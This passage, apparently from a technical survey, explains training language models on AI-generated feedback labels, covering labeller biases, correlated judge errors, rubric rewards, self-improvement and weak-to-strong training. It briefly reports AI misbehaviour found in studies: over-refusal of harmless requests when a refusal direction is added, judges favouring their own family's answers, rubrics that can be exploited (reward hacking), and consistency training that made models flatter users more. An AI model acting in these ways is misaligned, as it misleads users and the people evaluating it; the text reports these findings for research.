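| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same at equal length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same at equal length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (fine-tuned model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| The same at equal length | 78% | 91% |

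When evaluators compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they split evenly on summaries and almost evenly on helpful answers. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, a label cost 67 US cents from a person and 6 cents from a model, based on GPT-4's prices.

The harmlessness result is puzzling because people more often rated the assistant trained with model labels harmless, even though its reward model predicted their choices about harm slightly less accurately than the one trained on human labels (69.7 per cent against 72.1). Agreement with human labels is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a labeller will be in training.

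Smaller labellers matched human choices less often. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 did so 78.0 per cent of the time, the next size down 73.8 per cent, and the smallest 62.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Even so, evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the smallest labeller's labels to the fine-tuned model's 68 per cent of the time, which is not significantly below the 71 per cent achieved with the largest labeller.

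Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The labeller rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each. With the smallest model as labeller, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the fine-tuned model's 74 per cent of the time. They preferred them to summaries from the version with a reward model 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent at equal length. A likely reason is that a reward model goes out of date as training changes the answers, while the labeller can judge each new answer afresh.

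On helpful dialogue, the starting model also served as the labeller, and evaluators still preferred the trained version to the original 66 per cent of the time. So a model can improve using its own judgments, partly because judging an answer can be easier than writing one.

### When the labeller is the stronger model

Developers fine-tuned many open models of 2023 on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained them on preference labels from its stronger successor, GPT-4. The second stage brought large gains, which developers credited to learning from feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gains came instead from the model learning from GPT-4 for the first time.

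One study trained two versions of each of several base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, using the same set of user prompts. The first version was trained in the usual way, with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts and then DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the rest. The second had only supervised fine-tuning, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each version's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

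The usual recipe beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone, often by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat the usual recipe with every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the labels, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4. These results held even though the same model acted as labeller and final judge, which should have favoured training on its preferences.

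Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Labels can only move the student towards the best of its own answers, few of which are good, while copying the teacher moves it to around the 80th percentile.

A feedback loop with a stronger labeller can therefore pass on the labeller's ability. Suppose a small model gives the right dose of a medicine in one attempt out of four, and GPT-4, which has learned the dose, marks that attempt as best. After training, the small model gives the right dose every time. Training sharpened the small model, which could already produce the answer, but the information about which answer to favour came from GPT-4. A higher test score after such training does not show that the small model worked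 anything out for itself.

Some of the gain in Lee's main experiment may also be ability borrowed from the labeller, which was much larger than the model being trained. The baseline model for summaries had also been fine-tuned on weak examples, which were Reddit users' own summaries. Evaluators preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the users' summaries 79 per cent of the time. But the smallest labeller did nearly as well as the largest, so borrowed ability can't explain the whole gain.

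Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to instruction-following and warn against extending it to human feedback. People often write worse answers than they would choose, especially when they have to write many, so their comparisons can teach a model things that their demonstrations don't. But GPT-4 can write a good answer as easily as it can judge one. Writing may also be cheaper, since judging means reading the prompt and two answers.

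The base model also mattered. In one test, labels from the same strong judge helped Mistral 7B much more than Llama 7B, whichever model wrote the answers being compared. Mistral scored 71.1 per cent after training on comparisons between its own answers and 68.5 per cent after training on comparisons between Llama's. Llama scored 45.0 per cent with its own answers and 47.6 per cent with Mistral's.

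The developer of the strongest model has no better model to use as a labeller. Model labellers can still apply written principles and save money, but they can't transfer abilities that no model has.

### Random errors and shared errors

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, which is no better than the agreement between Lee's best model labeller and people. But errors by people and by models can behave very differently when a developer collects more labels. If five labellers are each right 73 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

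$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.73^k\,0.27^{5-k} \approx 0.87$$

If the five labels come from runs of one model that makes the same mistakes every time, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time, and the extra four runs add nothing. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 runs of their best labeller, with some randomness to vary its reasoning, lowered its agreement with people from 78.0 per cent to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent, perhaps because the randomness made the reasoning worse.

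Using different models seems an obvious remedy, but their mistakes overlap too. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge and about 94 per cent expected from a panel of independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on 51 of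 the 1,000 questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. People also share some mistakes, but less often. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on Kohli's three sets of questions.

More accurate models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Each was 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors. Mixing strong and weak judges helped somewhat: when Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six strong ones, the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5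 per cent. However, a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent.

On pairs of answers about safety, those three models matched the reference labels only 71 per cent of the time. Their majority vote matched 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the mixed panel. Some of these mismatches may reflect a different view of what is harmful rather than a mistake. Adding more votes from similar models will not bring the labels closer to what people chose.

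The difference between random and systematic errors also matters in training. If people choose the wrong answer at random in 27 per cent of pairs, a reward model with enough data can still learn what the better answers have in common, because people chose them in the other 73 per cent. If a model labeller picks the longer answer whenever two are close, more data will train the reward model to favour length more strongly. *ABC-Align* (2026) concludes more generally that more labels from the same model cannot average away a persistent bias, so correcting it takes some outside source of truth.

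### Position, length and style

Many model judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 picked the same position again in 18 per cent of cases, and the smallest did so in 56 per cent. In those cases, the largest nearly always favoured the summary it read first, and the smallest the one it read second. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of comparisons by judges from four older families of open models. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict half the time, so position influenced these judges to some extent.

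Developers can cancel this bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee's team did. This takes twice as many judgments, and any pair whose verdict flips with the order becomes a tie.

Length is harder to correct, because a developer can't swap the lengths of two answers without changing anything else. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing of substance. People have a similar weakness. Lee's fine-tuned model wrote summaries of 132 characters on average. Training with human labels raised this to 161, and training with model labels to 164.

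Model judges may also favour writing like their own. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. To separate favouritism from answer quality, they compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. Judges from the writer's family gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Much of this seems to come from familiarity. On average, judges gave each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave a token of another family's answer, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61 per cent.

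Yang and colleagues studied whether models favour their own answers when judging. They used only pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good, so a judge had little reason to favour either. Across 20 models, more capable judges were often no fairer, and some were less fair. Asking the judge to compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced this bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

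Model judges do not always favour their own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a test in several languages that detected no such preference. Where the bias exists, its effect on training depends on who wrote the candidates. If only one candidate comes from the labeller's family, the labeller may favour it. If the model being trained writes both, a labeller that favours predictable text could still push that model, pair by pair, towards the labeller's own way of writing.

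### Grading against rubrics

Judging one quality at a time is also the idea behind rubrics, which now let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no automatic check. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the method, a model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, with $g_k = 1$ for yes and 0 for no. Good features have positive weights $w_k$ and bad ones have negative weights. The reward is

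$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

If a user asks whether a mole on their arm looks dangerous, a rubric might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for listing warning signs, 2 for staying under 200 words, and −4 for offering a diagnosis. Avoiding a diagnosis counts as earning 4 points, so the maximum is 14. An answer over 200 words with the advice and the warning signs but no diagnosis scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14, or 0.86. A shorter answer with the same content plus a diagnosis scores 10/14, or 0.71. An empty answer would score 0.43 because it is short and contains no diagnosis, so the weights need to be chosen with care.

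A rubric gives more detailed feedback than a single comparison, since seven yes-or-no verdicts carry up to seven bits. It can also supplement an automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical solution whose final answer is right.

Some developers pay experts to write the criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small test with 402 prompts and about seven expert-curated criteria for each. After training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model met every criterion on 30 of 81 held-out prompts, up from 21, and its answers became a third shorter. The average score rose only from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers had also used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the true gain may be smaller.

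Models can also write the criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared rubrics written by three models with a version that people had revised. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter, which suggests that people mostly tightened criteria that were vague or too lenient.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) went further and used no human annotation or stronger model for training. Its judge compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each alone, and the criteria change as training proceeds, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them. In 70.5 per cent of comparisons, human readers preferred the trained model's creative writing to the starting model's, and this gain can't have come from a stronger teacher.

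Many model judges now reason in writing before they decide. In Lee's experiments, asking for an explanation first raised judges' agreement with people on summaries from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent. Reasoning first can also make a judge overconfident. Bai and colleagues found that such a judge gave its chosen answer a probability near 100 per cent, and they got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

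More recent systems train the judge as well. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to reason through them and choose an answer. Both are rewarded when the choice matches a known preference label. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), the judge's reasoning follows an explicit general rubric, while the detailed criteria vary with the answers it compares.

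Neither rubrics nor reasoning removes shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised kind of judge, even when set to reason at length. Both kinds of judge gave lower grades than human raters did. Kohli's panel was still worth only about two independent judges when its members reasoned before answering.

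### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

If a model labeller's errors are consistent, people can measure them on a small sample and correct the rest. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the labeller's bias as any difference between the probability that a person prefers an answer and the probability that the model does. A simple correction has the model label $N$ pairs, has both the model and people label $n$ others, and adds the average difference between them:

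$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{z}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(z_j - \hat{z}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the model's label and $z$ the human one, each 1 or 0. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the more cautious of two answers. The model picks the cautious answer in 62 per cent of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, the model picks it 61 per cent of the time and people pick it 56 per cent of the time. Subtracting that 5-point difference from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 57 per cent.

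The saving depends on how often the model and people disagree on individual pairs. If they disagree on 9 per cent of the 400, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000 human labels alone. At 25 per cent, which is closer to what Lee found, it is no more precise than one from the 400 human labels alone, and giving the model's labels less weight would improve it only modestly.

Model judges can also reduce the number of true labels needed for a related task, measuring how good a model is. As Kohli reports, Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that no correction can cut that number by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses. A larger reduction therefore requires a judge more accurate than the model in training, which the developer of the strongest model can't get.

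Training itself can also include a correction, as in *ABC-Align*, which combines a small share of true labels with many from a model. On school mathematics problems, its method outperformed the alternatives when 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the labels were true, with the largest advantage at 5 per cent. Mixing the labels without a correction may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on such a mix of human and model labels, and it did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

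Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to identify the mistakes a panel of judges shares and choose how to combine their votes. Across eight sets of questions about factual accuracy, their method selected a plain majority vote every time, so the main benefit there was knowing how far to trust that vote. Liu and colleagues report that many systems still keep some human supervision for reasons like these.

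### What people still decide

When models do the labelling, people make fewer decisions, but each one affects far more of the training. People still choose the labelling model, the prompts, the principles or rubrics, and the weight of each criterion. Even when a model drafts the criteria, people choose its instructions and decide whether to accept the draft. Lee and colleagues argue that in fields such as medicine, law and employment, trained human experts should remain the standard against which developers check model labels.

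Anthropic's researchers chose the principles for Constitutional AI themselves, in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and said a wider group should redevelop them. They also noted that the principles deserve careful study because they contain so few words. Anyone can read 32 principles and object to one, which nobody can do with 135,296 comparisons.

In Coyne's terms, a model labeller is best suited to extending its designers' judgment. It can give evidence of what the public thinks only if somebody checks its labels against the public's views, and it has no standing to decide for the public. When a small human sample is used to correct model labels, who those people are matters more. If 400 human labels correct 10,000 from a model, the result follows the views of whoever gave the 400.

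## How a model can learn from a judge no better than itself

In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same model wrote the answers and labelled them, and training on its labels still improved it. This is puzzling because a model should already give the better answer if it can recognize it, and its labels should be worthless if it can't. The data-processing inequality, a rule from information theory, seems to make the result more puzzling, because processing a source can't add to the information it contains about something else. A model therefore can't learn a new fact about the world by rereading its own output.

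However, labels can be useful even when many of them are wrong, as long as the judge approves good answers at a higher rate than bad ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 25 of 100 attempts, then rereads each attempt and approves 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. It is a poor judge, since it approves 20 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. But keeping only the approved answers still raises accuracy from 25 to 40 per cent, and training on them can make 40 per cent the model's usual score.

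### Four tests of the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use this improvement to measure the generation–judgment gap, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it writes them. If a model is right with probability $p$, and approves correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} - p$$

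In the example the gap is 15 percentage points. It is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. To estimate it, the team sampled 128 answers per question from various base models and had each model judge its own. The results for three Qwen-2 models show how much the task matters:

| Model size | Sudokus solved | Gap on sudokus (points) | Trivia questions answered | Gap on trivia (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
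| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

The sudokus had four rows and four columns. Solving one may take trial and error, but checking a finished grid only means confirming that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Judging its own grids nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, but the smaller models gained nothing because they couldn't carry out even this simple check. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in pretraining, but few sudokus.

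A mathematical proof should also be easier to check than to find, because the reader only has to follow steps that the writer had to discover. The closest evidence comes from school and competition mathematics, where the team scored only the final answer. With nearly every method, very small models gained nothing from judging themselves. Medium and large ones always gained when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the share of the possible improvement they achieved rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. Proofs may be harder to judge than these results suggest, because one false step ruins a proof, and a model that made the step because of a false belief will probably approve it.

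Factual questions look unpromising in the table. Song and colleagues' explanation, that a model has either learned the answer or hasn't and so won't benefit from rereading its guess, is too simple according to *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026). Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them after every pass through the text. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough repetition, but further training on unrelated facts widened it again by damaging recall much more than recognition.

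Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 for facts that the web covers moderately well. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones. If those rates held for its own guesses, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. But the researchers supplied the false scores in that test, whereas a model that judges its own work has to reject mistakes that were plausible enough for it to write. This may be why Song and colleagues measured almost no gap. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but, when judging answers, still accepted the old one.

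On a moral question, neither search nor memory seems to be the obstacle. Suppose a user asks for help reading a partner's private messages. A base model can easily write a reply that helps or one that objects. In the wifi example, Anthropic's model could criticise its own harmful advice as soon as somebody asked. So the gap needs a different explanation from the one that works for sudokus. The gap is also difficult to measure here, because someone first has to decide which reply is right.

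### When checking is easier than finding

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains self-improvement as doing a search in advance. In its theory, sharpening means training a model towards the answers it scores highest, with no outside judge. The simplest score is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. The model can easily calculate this for any given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be far harder.

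For example, a model might start its answer with word A 60 per cent of the time and word B 40 per cent. Three continuations are equally likely after A, so each of those answers has a probability of 20 per cent. After B, one continuation follows nine times in ten, which gives that answer a probability of 36 per cent. A program that always picks the most likely next word will start with A and miss the most likely answer. A program that samples several complete answers and compares their probabilities will probably find it.

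Training can build the result of that search into the model. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability, the reweighting formula raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the power is 3, and the best answer in the example rises from 36 to 66 per cent. Huang and colleagues prove that once an answer has more than half the probability, picking the most likely word each time always finds it. The model has learned no new facts, but it can now immediately give an answer that previously took many samples to find. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which limits the information a model can contain but not how much computation it takes to use that information.

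A likely answer is not necessarily right. In Huang and colleagues' tests, choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat taking one answer at random for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat building an answer from the most likely word at each step. For some weak models, an answer's probability was a poor guide to whether it was correct. The method also favoured short answers, which left no room for reasoning, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer.

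The team then fine-tuned a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on its own most probable answers. Relative to the word-by-word baseline, its accuracy rose by 19 per cent on competition mathematics and 12 per cent on logic puzzles, but by less than 2 per cent on school mathematics. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Zhang and colleagues found that concentrating a model's probability in this way gave no consistent benefit on the harder AIME problems.

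Huang and colleagues also prove a limit. For any method that only samples answers and scores them, the number of samples needed grows with

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. If that answer turns up once in a thousand attempts, $C$ is 1,000. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can escape this limit, but the proof covers simplified models in which trying one answer reveals something about others that the model has not tried. This is the same reason why practice on easy problems can help with hard ones.

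The gap may also explain why a reward model helps when people supply the labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports careful experiments in which using a reward model worked better than training directly on people's comparisons with DPO, even though a reward model can't contain more information about their preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with human ones. After DPO the model won 49.7 per cent of the time, and a second pass over the same labels brought this to 52.2. A reward model trained on those labels then ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO on the best and worst of each set raised the figure to 59.3.

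The proposed explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, so a limited number of labels can train an accurate judge before they can train a good writer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested this with two experiments that removed the difference in difficulty. One cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as easy as judging it. The extra round then raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 per cent. The other rewarded overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a perfect judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. In that experiment, the extra round slightly lowered the overlap score. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because removing the supposed cause almost eliminated the benefit.

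### Values that ordinary writing hardly uses

The moral example needs another explanation, and *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers one. A model represents a prompt and an answer as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space can stand for a property such as rudeness. Young's latent value hypothesis is that pretraining on human writing creates directions for what people consider harmful, and that a constitution leads the model to use them. In ordinary writing the model would use them little, because pretraining rewards it for predicting every word, and most words have nothing to do with values.

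Young's example has two dimensions and three directions. The true safety of an answer lies along $v^* = (1, 0)$. Ordinary writing favours $w = (0.1, 0.995)$, which is nearly at right angles to safety. When the model judges answers under a constitution, it favours $v_c = (0.95, 0.31)$. The score of an answer along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the model's preference between two answers depends on the difference in their scores. Training with the usual KL penalty adds $v_c/\beta$ to $w$. With $\beta$ at 1, the new direction is

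$$w + v_c = (0.1 + 0.95,\; 0.995 + 0.31) = (1.05,\; 1.305)$$

or about (0.63, 0.78) after rescaling to length one. Its overlap with safety has risen from 0.1 to 0.63.

Suppose a safe answer is at (1, 0) and a harmful one is at (−1, 0), and they are alike in every other way. Before training, the model would write the safe answer rather than the harmful one 55 per cent of the time. Asked to judge the two under the constitution, it would prefer the safe one 87 per cent of the time. After training, it writes the safe one 89 per cent of the time. So the untrained model could already judge which answer was better, but that judgement had little effect on which one it wrote.

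For small amounts of training, Young proves that safety improves exactly when

$$v_c^{\top}\,\Sigma_w\,v^* > 0$$

where $\Sigma_w$ describes how the properties of the model's own answers vary together. If they vary equally and independently in all directions, the condition says only that $v_c$ and $v^*$ are less than 90 degrees apart. If some properties go together, a constitution can help indirectly. One that asks only for politeness would make a model safer if its polite answers also tend to be its safe ones. Young also describes improvement as depending on $v_c$ matching safety better than $w$ does, but the theorem doesn't require this. A mediocre judge is enough, as in the example of the model that approved more wrong answers than right ones.

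A constitution can also make the model worse, because the internet contains cruelty and advice on manipulation as well as discussions of ethics. If a constitution brings up the direction (−0.8, 0.6), the sum is (−0.7, 1.595), or (−0.40, 0.92) after rescaling, and the model writes the safe answer only 20 per cent of the time. Young suggests that even well-meant instructions to be authentic or to avoid preaching might have this effect, and recommends testing constitutions by training on them as well as reading them.

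Even the best constitution has a ceiling, which depends on how well the model's internal representation captures safety. Young measures this with a correlation, $\rho$. If safety scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a perfect judge who picks the safer of two answers gains $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average over a random pick ($\pi$ is the ordinary 3.14 here). A judge who sees only what the model represents gains $\rho\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, and so falls short by

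$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.8, the judge picks the safer answer about 80 per cent of the time and gets 80 per cent of the possible gain. More labels from the same model would not recover the other 20 per cent, though a larger model might.

### How well Young's premises hold up

The hypothesis treats safety as a single direction. Young supports this by citing Arditi and colleagues, who found that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction exists even in base models, which suggests that pretraining creates it. But refusal is a narrow behaviour, and a model might have a clear direction for it without having one for tact or fairness.

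Young relaxes the premise in an appendix. The result still holds if safety is a smooth curve instead of a straight line, as long as more of something is always better. It fails for qualities such as assertiveness, formality and detail, where the best amount is in the middle. For example, pushing a model towards more detail helps if its answers are too brief but makes them worse if they are already too long.

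Different values can also correspond to different directions in the model. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 60 degrees apart, a 120-degree range of constitutions improves both. If they are 150 degrees apart, the range shrinks to 30 degrees, and most constitutions improve one and worsen the other. Researchers could measure this angle in a real model.

The argument that the gap exists is weaker. Young calculates that judgment beats ordinary writing by assuming that a constitution brings up almost exactly the right direction, which is most of what needs explaining. The theory can't predict from a constitution's wording which direction it will bring up, and a model might represent some values well even though no wording brings them up.

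Young ran no new experiments, and most of the existing findings that fit the hypothesis would fit others too. For example, larger labellers match human choices more often, but this would be true under any theory in which larger models understand more. A good test would be to estimate $v_c$ for several constitutions before training, then check whether its overlap with a separately measured safety direction predicts which trained model ends up safest.

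Strictly speaking, self-judging does bring new information into the system, although Young and many others say it doesn't. Somebody writes the constitution and chooses the prompts, and in Young's own example the constitution alone determines whether the same model becomes safer or more dangerous.

Young predicts that self-judging will fail for values missing from pretraining, such as the norms of a culture with little writing online, or attitudes that changed after the training text was collected. These would still need human feedback. The prediction is plausible, but "feedback" should include more than comparisons. If a new norm can be explained in words the model understands, a person can add it to the constitution. Comparisons matter most for norms that people can recognise but have trouble stating.

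### Why the gains level off

Song and colleagues also let models judge themselves repeatedly. In each round, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answered school mathematics questions, marked their own answers right or wrong, and trained on the ones they marked right. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of every size.

Suppose the model that starts with 25 correct answers in 100 always gives the same verdict on the same answer. After one round of training, it produces only answers that it approves, of which 40 per cent are correct. When it judges these, it also approves the 60 per cent that are wrong, so a second round changes nothing. In practice, a model's verdict on the same answer varies from one reading to the next, so the improvement is spread over a few rounds.

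Song and colleagues also found that, although accuracy on a single attempt rose with each round, the share of questions that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in many attempts fell. The model had probably rejected some unusual but correct answers. Some of the apparent gain was also superficial. In the first round, the two smallest models improved by more than the gap could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

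In an influential earlier paper, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write answers, score them and train on its own scores. Song and colleagues say the paper's results level off in much the same way. They add that earlier projects of this kind didn't separate the gap from other effects of training, so a higher score after a round might partly reflect changes such as better formatting.

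A model can get more from judging its own answers by checking them in several ways. When Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed three different checks by the same model, the gap for a 72-billion-parameter model was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. Changing the criteria during training, as Motwani and colleagues did, may help for longer. Training a model's judging along with its writing, as DeepSeek does, could reopen the gap, but DeepSeek's method also uses human annotations, which add outside information.

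Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see self-improvement as one case of making a model consistent with itself. If a model's answer to a factual question changes when the user mentions an opinion, at least one of the answers must be wrong, and training can penalise the mismatch without identifying which. Because the penalty compares several answers at once, it can catch faults that a judge who reads one answer at a time would miss. But a model's answers could be consistent and still wrong, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining the penalty with ordinary training on correct answers or rewards. They also cite a controlled experiment in which consistency training made models flatter users more.

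### Weak labels for a strong model

If a judge can be useful without being as good as the writer, a weaker model might be able to train a stronger one. People may soon be in the same position as the weaker model, supervising models that know more than they do. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023 by fine-tuning strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models generally did better than the weaker models that had supplied the labels.

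A strong model can become more accurate than the labels it is trained on because it already has concepts that the weak model lacks. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes this line of work as eliciting behaviour from base models. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets the sarcastic ones wrong. For the strong model, "is this review positive?" is a much simpler rule than one with an exception for sarcasm, so it may learn the simple rule and get the sarcastic reviews right. If it trains for long enough, or if the mistakes follow a pattern that is easy to learn, it may copy them instead.

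Weak judges are less reliable at picking out a strong model's best answers. Song and colleagues paired writers and judges of different sizes and measured how much better the answers the judge favored were than the writer's average. The improvement was greater with larger judges and smaller with larger writers, whose remaining mistakes were harder to spot. When the judge was smaller than the writer, there was sometimes no improvement.

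### What a pair of weak answers can teach

Geng and colleagues went further and made the answers weak as well. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. To make preference pairs, they had a small model and an even smaller one answer the same prompts, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. Nobody judged the answers. The original Tülu 3 recipe used answers from much larger models and about 10,000 dollars' worth of judgments by GPT-4o. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, where the starting model scored 57.2:

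| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | (several models, most of them stronger) | 63.0 |

The averages make the teachers look weaker than they were. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 per cent on competition mathematics, twice the student's 31.2 before training, so the student could have learned some mathematics from it. About a third of the total gain came from a single test in which a model judged chat answers. The Llama pair's result on school mathematics is cleaner evidence. The Llama model scored 75.7 per cent, just below the student's 76.0, and training raised the student to 81.5. In the cleanest experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to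 prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when the team reversed the labels. The effect seems to be real, but it is small when the student has nothing else to learn from the teachers.

Supervised fine-tuning on weak answers can make a model worse. Another experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of answers from older, weaker models. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

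Suppose two replies to a question about a mole are both clumsy and too long, but only one says when to see a doctor. Fine-tuning on the better reply teaches the student everything in it, including the clumsiness. Training on the pair with DPO teaches mainly what differs, because it raises the probability of one reply while lowering that of the other, so the effects of their shared faults roughly cancel. The difference between the replies gives a direction of improvement that neither contains alone, and a student already better than both can still move in that direction.

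A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues illustrates this. They used the number of bold headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality, and started with a model that averaged 5.9. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. A contrast between two answers gives the model a direction but no stopping point, so training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

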